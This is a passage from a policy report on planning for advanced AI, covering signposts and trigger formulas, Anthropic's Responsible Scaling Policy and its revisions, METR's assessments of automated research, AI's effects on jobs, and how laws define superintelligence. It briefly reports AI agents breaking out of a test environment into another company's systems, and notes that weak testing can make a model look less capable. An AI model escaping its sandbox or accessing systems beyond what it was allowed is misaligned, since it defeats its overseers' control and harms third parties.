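The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary, adopted in 2012, is an example of a plan with signposts. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, and reviews them every five years, with a fuller review every ten. When the sea began to rise faster, it brought forward the raising of some riverside defences from 2065 to 2050. It must decide by 2040 what will follow the Thames Barrier, so that the successor is working by 2070. Sea level is a useful signpost because it changes decades before the flood, and because tide gauge readings are hard to dispute.

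The same reasoning gives a trigger for AI if its progress follows a steady trend:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(warning needed ÷ doubling time).

Suppose a measure takes 12 months to prepare and must be in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete, its time horizon, doubles every three months, as it roughly did in the year to February 2026, it will double four times in those 12 months. Preparation must therefore start when the time horizon reaches 160 ÷ 16 = 10 hours, a level the best models had already passed by that February. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the trigger would be about 49 hours, but in May 2026 METR couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

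The warning period also has to cover the time it takes officials to notice the signpost. If they check once a year, they may see it 12 months late, so they need up to 24 months of warning and the trigger falls to about 38 minutes. With quarterly checks, the trigger is five hours.

The corps of inspectors takes four years to train. The horizon would double 16 times in that period, so the trigger would be a task that takes nine seconds. There is no useful signpost at that level, so training has to start based on present evidence.

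### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment states in advance which measures will follow if a signpost is reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that promises tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. People who disagree about when AI will reach that level can still agree on what to do if it does. Developers also make the promise before they know how much they will have to give up to keep it.

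In 2023 the team that later became METR developed the idea with AI companies. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Anthropic wrote its policy when language models were essentially chat programs. It matched levels of AI capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 added protections for models that could help people build biological and similar weapons. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes wording from the policy that implied Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

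In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed small lapses from the first year. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look weaker than it is. The company then extended the interval between tests to six months.

### The weapons threshold

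Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not established whether the model needed them. Its policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it, so Anthropic did not have to settle the question before acting.

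When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, three months before it activated its ASL-3 protections, it judged that the model didn't need them but that a successor might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began building the safeguards in advance. They included AI classifiers that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content, more than 100 security controls, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits would slow a thief down and give the company time to notice. Anthropic also said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that the new model was below the threshold.

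Anthropic slightly weakened the promised measure just before it was due. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The company called the revision minor, but employees with access to the weights are among the people best placed to steal them.

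Further testing did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long trial with people working in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for its users, without definitive evidence that the system had crossed OpenAI's threshold.

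The threshold was a poor measurement but a fairly good trigger, because Anthropic acted without being sure the threshold had been crossed. That was acceptable because Anthropic found the safeguards manageable. A company or government would be much more reluctant to act on such doubt if that meant stopping its main work.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty also weakened its public case. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a similar effect in laboratory games about climate tipping points. Groups tended to cooperate when they knew fairly precisely where the danger began, but cooperation collapsed when it could begin anywhere in a wide range.

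### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires regular reports on overall risk and a public roadmap of dated, nonbinding goals, instead of fixed safeguards for each level.

The company's reasons were that thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and no single company could achieve the highest levels of security. It also argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

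Critics answered that the change was larger than the company admitted. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the policy had always allowed revision if competitors made no similar promises. A commenter there replied that the policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and that some now disregard such promises from any developer.

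Both sides' accounts fit the same pattern, in which Anthropic kept the promise that was moderately expensive and withdrew the one that might have lost it its market position. A government should therefore count on a voluntary commitment only as far as the company could keep it without losing its market position to rivals that did not. The current policy partly reflects this, since some of its commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

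Some developers promised less from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon 25% on whether its policy would pause development. Amazon promises not to deploy a model without suitable safeguards, but it is unclear whether "deploy" includes internal use.

### The threshold for automated research

Internal use matters most for the threshold closest to superintelligence, AI that speeds up AI research, because an unreleased model can do that as well as a released one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats this threshold as met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI capability doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

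Doubling the speed of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a doubled year has to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the speed of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, while measured progress had not quite doubled.

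METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which extends well below and above the threshold of 2. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration below a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the study, disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the public evidence that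 the threshold had been crossed.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still objected to the first, since METR had measured the speed-up using closely related models.

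Deciding based on expectations has a clear advantage, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, and Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But a threshold that someone can meet by expecting to meet it is a forecast, and if-then commitments were meant to avoid depending on forecasts. Outsiders can't check this forecast either, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

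The policy lists plans for when the threshold is met, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, but Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of having met it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents these steps as voluntary.

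### Who checks, and how often

Developers have the best data on their own models, but they also have a strong interest in what evaluations find. Outside evaluators have less to gain but need access and time. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and AI kept improving in the meantime. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publicly assesses its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date.

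A government cannot leave the checking entirely to them. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's November determination in its newsroom or on its policy page, so an official who watched only those would have missed it. The UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues find that no body is responsible for working out which ones AI crises would require. Each signpost needs a named official, a source of evidence and a response. An invented register for a health ministry might begin like this:

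| Signpost | Evidence | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research at a leading developer runs at twice its earlier speed | Outside evaluators, securities filings | Quarterly | Start every measure that takes about a year |
| A developer can't rule out that its model helps make weapons | Safety reports published with each model | At each major release | Review stocks of vaccines and protective equipment |
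| A downloadable model finds software flaws as well as the best commercial one | Tests by a government AI institute | At each major release | Hospitals restore records from offline copies as a drill |
| No leading developer's models improve for a year | Independent benchmarks | Twice a year | Pause spending on specialised measures |

The last row, unlike the others, is a signpost for slower progress. Without one, a plan can only grow. The responses also vary in cost, so planners can respond to ambiguous evidence with a cheap step, such as a drill, and hold off on expensive ones until the evidence is clearer.

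### Retiring a scenario

Scenario sets stay in use longer than they should. The US government's National Planning Scenarios date from the mid-2000s, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the scenarios still shaped the official list of response capabilities long after the threats had changed.

Officials should drop a scenario when events contradict one of its necessary conditions, as AI progress in 2026 contradicted one for the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario. Any measure that helped only in the dropped scenario then needs a new justification or an end date.

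Missed dates are harder to judge, because authors can keep moving them. Planners can address this by writing down early what would count against the scenario. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario depends on automated research setting off rapid self-improvement by 2029. Its users could agree now to stop planning for Take-Off by 2030 if outside evaluators find by mid-2028 that AI no longer speeds up research at the leading developers. They would then decide separately whether to plan for a later version. They should keep the old text and their reasons for dropping it, in case new evidence supports the scenario again.

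Planners can treat a condition as fact once independent sources have measured it and the remaining uncertainty would not change what they do. By Anthropic's own account and METR's, AI now substantially speeds up research at the company, so every scenario should include this, even those in which progress is slow. Whether the acceleration will become self-reinforcing is still unknown, so scenarios should differ on it. Once planners treat a condition as fact, they move the measures that depend on it from the contingency plan to the ordinary budget.

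## Planning for jobs and training

Training a radiologist takes about ten years from entry to medical school, so a health ministry that sets student numbers today is planning for the late 2030s. The right number depends heavily on what AI can do by then, and the best-known forecast on the subject led to bad advice.

### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

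American hospitals kept training radiologists. They offered 1,239 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). Radiologists' average pay rose from about $350,000 to $571,000 in the decade to 2025, while consumer prices rose by a little over a third. The number of practising radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, but hospitals still can't find enough.

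Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains why radiologists still have jobs even though AI can read scans. Most early models looked for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from a hospital not included in their training. Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took 36% of radiologists' time, though the study counted teaching and hands-on procedures, which many radiologists don't do. Payment and insurance rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

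Demand for scans grew as well. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital read CT scans almost twice as fast, and nobody lost their job. Doctors ordered more scans because results came back sooner. Something similar may be happening with AI, since radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Hinton's forecast about the technology has held up much better than his advice about training. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reported tests, on more than 237,000 examinations, of AI models that draft findings for a whole scan. The drafts had rates of serious errors comparable to or lower than those in the radiologists' original reports. Radiologists who used the models worked 27% faster on CT scans and 31% faster on X-rays,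 but they still checked and signed every report. In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis.

If American hospitals had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, the country would now have more than 5,000 fewer of them. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, finds the case reassuring for most other jobs, but only as long as nobody builds AGI. It can't show what would happen if AI could do every part of a radiologist's job.

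### The software developers

Software developers need no licence, and computers can test much of their code. In October 2026, AI agents took part in one in three proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026).

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19% is relative, so it would also result if employment fell from 100 to 85 in the exposed jobs while it grew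 from 100 to 105 in the less exposed ones.

AI is probably not the only cause. Job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and fell as interest rates rose. But a general slump would probably hit experienced developers too, and demand for them is recovering. Expansión reports that they accounted for 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, and the number of computer programmers, who mainly write code to other people's specifications, to fall by 7%.

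Anthropic's hiring shows the same pattern. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* reports that the junior share of the company's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, although total technical hiring rose. A third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

A company that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can recruit experienced people from elsewhere later. If every company does this, the supply of experienced people eventually runs out. Radiology kept its training places despite a forecast that the job would disappear, because public money and hospital programmes pay for them. Nobody has a similar duty to train software developers.

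### Jobs in the UK scenarios

GO-Science's five scenarios for 2030 show how far apart the outcomes for workers could be.

| Scenario | Who loses work | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Mostly junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy | Many take much lower pay |
| Open Frontier | Junior staff and some middle managers in technology, finance and professional services | Most find work, often at much lower pay |
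| Augmented Growth | People in routine roles | Many new roles appear and unemployment stays stable |
| Transformation Economy | People in many jobs that AI can do remotely | Only half find new work, and unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Take-Off | The same groups, with more extensive automation | Only half find new work, and unemployment exceeds recession levels |

AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms use AI mainly to produce more. In Transformation Economy, firms hand whole projects to AI. Jobs are also safer in Augmented Growth than in Open Frontier, even though AI is more capable in Augmented Growth. To estimate job losses, an employment ministry therefore needs to forecast what firms and regulators will do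 as well as how AI will progress.

Growth and unemployment can rise together. In Transformation Economy, people who lose their jobs spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing fast, but most of the gains go to people who own assets.

GO-Science assumes that half of displaced workers find new jobs. This figure does not come from a model, but it can still help with planning. If AI displaced 2 million British workers and half found new jobs, 1 million would remain out of work. In a workforce of about 36 million, that would add almost three percentage points to unemployment, nearly as much as the 2008 financial crisis did. A ministry can then check whether its job centres could handle a million more people, and how the result changes if a quarter or three quarters find work instead.

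### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh explain how AI could raise wages for years and later cause them to collapse. They treat work as a set of tasks ranked by how complex they are for a computer, and assume that machines take over the simplest tasks first. The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. If there is, machines can eventually do everything people do, which is how the model represents AGI. If there isn't, some work may always remain for people.

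Suppose a report sells for $500 and takes ten one-hour tasks. A person who does them all earns $50 an hour. If machines can do nine of the tasks for $1 each, the person spends one hour on the last task, and that hour is worth $491. Once a machine can do the tenth task for $1, nobody will pay a person more than $1 to do it.

The high wage before the collapse depends on customers wanting ten times as many reports at the same price, and on there being enough machines to produce them. If computing power is scarce, output grows only a little while many workers compete for the one task left, so wages can fall well before machines can do everything. Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, compares ordinary progress with scenarios in which AGI arrives in 20 years or in five. Wages keep rising under ordinary progress but eventually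 collapse in both AGI scenarios, even though output grows much faster.

Radiologists' pay fits the early part of this pattern, because the law allows only people to sign off on scans. If so, their high pay is not evidence that the job is safe. A ministry that watched only average wages would see them look healthy until shortly before they collapsed. A better warning sign would be the removal of one of the last barriers to automation, such as a major insurer agreeing to pay for scans that no doctor has read.

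The model leaves out the possibility that people will pay extra for a human teacher or nurse, or that voters will reserve some jobs for people. It also treats everyone's labour as interchangeable, but the 2026 data show young and experienced workers faring very differently.

### RAND's economic games

The report on jobs and public finances in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series draws on 26 Day After games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included people who had worked in government, leaders of companies and civic groups, AI policy specialists and think-tank researchers. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programmes could respond.

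They also thought the US tax system would fail when the government needed more money. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. A worker who loses a job pays less of both and may start claiming benefits. The total loss of revenue depends on who earns the extra profit and where. The US government can tax the profit of an American AI company, but in Transformation Economy the UK loses the wages while much of the profit goes abroad.

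The players also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist governments, and that slowing AI adoption to protect jobs could mean falling behind China. They found no easy answer to the second problem.

These games, like RAND's others, can't show how likely the crisis is, but anyone can check the point about taxes against the government's accounts. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and having legislators approve emergency spending in advance, so that it starts when displacement crosses a set threshold. It also recommends testing shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more paid care work before a crisis leaves no time for debate.

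### OpenAI's proposals

In its April 2026 paper, OpenAI also proposes support that starts automatically. Cash payments, training vouchers and more flexible unemployment benefits would begin when indicators cross set thresholds and end when conditions stabilise. The paper's other main proposals on jobs and income are:

- A public wealth fund that invests in AI companies and the wider economy and pays the returns to every citizen. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compares it to Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. AI companies would contribute some of the money.
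- Higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on lasting corporate profits from AI and possibly on automated labour, so that public programmes depend less on wages.
- Pilots of a 32-hour week at full pay, which would become permanent if output holds up.
- Paths into childcare, elder care, education and health care for people whose jobs disappear.

Some of these make sense even if superintelligence never arrives:

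| Measure | Worth having without superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic support | Yes | Ordinary recessions also cost people their jobs faster than legislatures act |
| 32-hour pilots | Yes | They are cheap and show which workplaces can keep up their output |
| Paths into care work | Yes | Ageing populations need more carers anyway |
| Public wealth fund | Partly | It can earn ordinary returns, but a large dividend needs a huge fund |
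| Lower taxes on wages, higher taxes on capital | Partly | It has other supporters, but the need is much greater if wages shrink as a share of income |
| Taxes on automated labour | Probably not | Where AI mostly helps workers, they would discourage tools that raise pay |

To pay $1,000 a year to each of about 320 million US citizens, the wealth fund would need $320 billion a year. At a return of 4% after inflation, that takes a fund of $8 trillion. A fund of $1 trillion would pay each citizen $125 a year. The fund could replace lost wages only if AI companies became extraordinarily profitable and the public owned a large part of them. But if the public waited for proof of those profits before buying shares, the shares would be expensive by then.

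The pilots are a much smaller commitment. A worker who moves from 40 hours a week to 32 has to produce 25% more per hour to keep output the same. In a 2022 British trial, 61 employers tried shorter hours for six months and 56 of them continued afterwards. They had all volunteered, so the trial is weak evidence about a hospital ward that needs a nurse present around the clock.

OpenAI would benefit if governments prepared for superintelligence by compensating people for its effects rather than restricting its development. The company was preparing to go public when it released the paper. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was the "most interested party" in the debate, though she thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory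 nihilism".

Some of the proposals would cost OpenAI money, which counts in their favour, but supporting a tax costs a company nothing until a bill sets the rate. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, pointed out that OpenAI's president was the biggest donor to a lobbying group that opposed the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. OpenAI also offers grants and up to $1 million in credits for its own models to people who develop the ideas. Planners can still use the proposals, because a benefit that helps in any recession is as useful whoever suggested it.

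### Choosing a trigger

RAND and OpenAI both leave open the hard part of automatic support, which is deciding what to measure. The obvious measures behave differently in the 2026 data.

Announced job cuts are a poor trigger for starting support. According to International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026), American employers blamed AI for 121,401 planned cuts between January and October, more than twice the total for 2025. The monthly figure peaked at 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October. If the threshold for support had been 20,000 cuts a month, support would have started in May and stopped by October. The figures also depend on what employers say, and a company may blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak.

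The overall unemployment rate is much harder to manipulate, but it can miss the people most affected so far, because a 19% gap among young workers in some occupations barely changes a national average. Most American unemployment insurance also requires past earnings, so a graduate who has never been hired gets nothing even after the trigger is met. Anthropic's report notes that laws protecting existing employees also fail to help people who haven't been hired.

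A measure of employment by age and occupation would detect this group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) introduced such a dashboard, built with the payroll company ADP. It measures relative employment, not hardship, so it could trigger support even when young people who didn't become programmers have found other jobs. A government could instead start support when the employment gap is large and youth unemployment is also rising.

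The trigger need not require proof that AI caused the job losses. A worker who loses a job in a recession needs the same help, and proving the cause of each loss would take longer than paying the benefit.

Unemployment support must also cover lasting job losses. The US Extended Benefits programme provides extra weeks of support when a state's unemployment is high and also higher than in recent years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment in some states stayed high for so long that it was no longer rising, and they risked losing the benefits. In late 2010, Congress let states compare current unemployment with an earlier year. If AI displaced workers permanently, a rule based on recent years would cut off the extra support while they were still out of work.

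### What governments have done

Governments have mostly adopted training and monitoring so far. In 2024 Singapore gave every citizen aged 40 or over S$4,000 (about US$3,000) for courses, citing the pace of technological change, including AI. In January 2026 the UK expanded its free AI training, aiming to reach 10 million workers by 2030. It has also set up a Future of Work Unit and plans an AI Economics Institute. GO-Science says both are studying how AI adoption affects jobs and growth.

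Short courses in AI tools suit Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, where people direct AI systems. They are much less useful in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where the new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Singapore's training money is useful in more of the scenarios because a person can spend it on a course in nursing as well as one in data analysis.

Governments are also large employers and can repeat the radiology mistake with their own staff. Resh, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?*, used an AI system to rate how generative AI would affect several hundred kinds of US federal job. The average rating was 3.56 for supporting workers' existing skills and 2.38 for replacing their tasks. They warn against staff cuts that assume AI will do the work. The ratings are weak evidence about 2035, because they cover only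 the near term and come from an AI reading job documents. They are still relevant to current staff cuts, which leave an agency relying on the AI available now.

### How many radiologists to train

A ministry deciding how many ten-year training places to offer has to compare the consequences of training too many people with those of training too few. Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten wrote three scenarios for radiologists in 2035, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr News. In all three, AI handles more routine work and people remain responsible for patients, but the scenarios differ on pay, job security and the number of radiologists. The optimistic one depends on demand for scans growing faster than the number each radiologist can handle.

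That comparison gives a simple formula:

radiologists needed = radiologists today × growth in scans ÷ growth in scans per radiologist.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 2,000 radiologists. If it admits no students this year, it will have 1,900 in ten years, after some radiologists retire and the students already in training qualify.

| Scenario | Scans | Scans per radiologist | Radiologists needed | Places needed this year |
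|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | × 1.54 | × 1.4 | 2,200 | 300 |
| AI drafts, doctors sign | × 1.68 | × 1.6 | 2,100 | 200 |
| AI reads and signs most scans | × 2 | × 5 | 800 | 0 |

Training a radiologist costs the public $500,000, which is wasted if the country doesn't need one. A missing radiologist costs an extra $150,000 a year for agency doctors or scans read abroad. If the country waits until a shortage appears to train a replacement, the training takes ten years, and the extra cost over that time is $1.5 million. The next table gives the cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

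| Places | AI progress slows | AI drafts, doctors sign | AI reads and signs | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 300 | 0 | 450 |
| 200 | 150 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 225 | 113 | 13 | 113 | 113 |
| 300 | 0 | 50 | 150 | 150 |

Hinton's advice (top row) costs nothing if he is right and up to $450 million if he is wrong. A ministry that refuses to estimate probabilities could admit 225 students, which minimizes the largest possible cost.

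A ministry that can estimate how likely each outcome is can do better. An extra training place saves $1.5 million if the country turns out to need it and wastes $500,000 if it doesn't, so it is worth funding when the chance of needing it is above 25%. The ministry should therefore stop training only if it is more than 75% sure that AI will read and sign most scans within ten years. It should admit all 300 trainees if the chance that AI progress slows is above 25%.

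These thresholds depend on the costs. A surplus radiologist has also lost ten years that could have gone into another career. If the ministry values that loss at $500,000, each surplus place costs $1 million and the threshold rises to 40%. Stopping then makes sense once the ministry is more than 60% sure that the places will be surplus.

The ministry can also reduce the cost of being wrong by admitting 300 medical students and letting them choose a specialty after five years, so that it can use what it learns about AI in the meantime. If moving a student to another specialty costs $100,000, the largest cost of admitting 300 falls from $150 million to $30 million, provided that other specialties still need doctors, which many might not in a world like Take-Off.

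If AI reads and signs most scans, the country will have 1,900 radiologists and need only 800, even if it admits no students this year. The surplus of 1,100 people is almost five times an intake of 225. A plan for that future should therefore concentrate on practicing radiologists, for example by paying for them to learn hands-on procedures.

The content of training matters as well as the number of places. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely hand a task to a machine unless they know it well enough to notice mistakes. In a 2004 trial of an early computer aid for reading mammograms, specialists who used it found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68%. Many of those using the aid seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the image was clear. As long as a doctor has to sign the report, trainees will therefore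 need to practise reading scans without AI.

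## Writing laws and commitments about systems that do not exist

A law on superintelligence needs a definition that a company lawyer, an inspector and a judge can each apply to a particular AI system and reach the same answer. Drafters usually test a definition on known cases, such as a hunting rifle, an antique and a toy for a firearms law. With superintelligence, they can test it only on systems the law should exclude, such as spam filters and translation apps, because there are no examples yet of what it should cover.

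### Four ways to define the target

A law or commitment can define a system by its potential effects on the world, its capabilities, the amount of computation used to train it, or what its developer intended to build.

| Definition by | Wrongly covers | Wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | A hacking tool of ordinary intelligence that could disable a police network | A superintelligence that nobody recognises as dangerous until it acts |
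| Ability | An AI that beats people at a long list of narrow tasks | An AI that does badly on weak tests |
| Training computation | A large but harmless model | A dangerous model that someone trained efficiently |
| Developer's intent | A start-up with grand ambitions and a poor model | A company that gets there by accident or stops announcing its goal |

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK in September 2026, defines the systems it covers by their effects. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers any AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to subvert human authorities or stop them from doing their jobs. Courts could apply this definition without measuring intelligence, but they would have to predict what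 an AI can do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Agents with the same skills might be able to shut down a police force's network, and a prosecutor could then argue that the bill bans an AI far short of superintelligence. A definition that required actual damage would avoid this argument, but it would apply too late to prevent irreversible harm.

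Ability is closest to what people mean by superintelligence, but somebody has to test for it. A developer can run weak tests, as Anthropic accidentally did in the first year of its safety policy.

Training computation is much easier to measure, and a developer knows the figure before training starts. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Any such threshold goes out of date. If computing power and efficiency each triple every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and the law would no longer cover it. Over the same period the largest training runs would grow about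 tenfold, so more ordinary commercial models would cross the threshold. To allow for this, the bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve.

The ban on blinding lasers covers only weapons specifically designed to blind, so it depends on intent. That works when a product's design shows its purpose. Several AI companies openly name superintelligence as their goal, so a law based on intent would be easy to apply at first, but the companies would probably then describe their goal differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this problem better by banning every toxic chemical except those held for a permitted purpose, in a suitable type and amount. The use of a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018 therefore broke the treaty, even though Novichoks were not yet on its lists. Nerve agents have few permitted uses,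 however, while a general-purpose AI model has millions of uses, so listing the permitted ones would be almost impossible.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes this demand and names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, lists signatories from both American parties, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President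 Obama's national security adviser.

The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. No current system comes close to meeting the "essentially all" requirement, since AI performance remains uneven outside work that a computer can check.

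People who agree on little else can sign the Statement partly because it leaves the hard details open. It does not specify who decides when a "broad" consensus exists. If "broad" means 90% of AI researchers, the prohibition might last for generations, but if it means 60%, one survey could end it. A statute would have to name a body, a procedure and a percentage.

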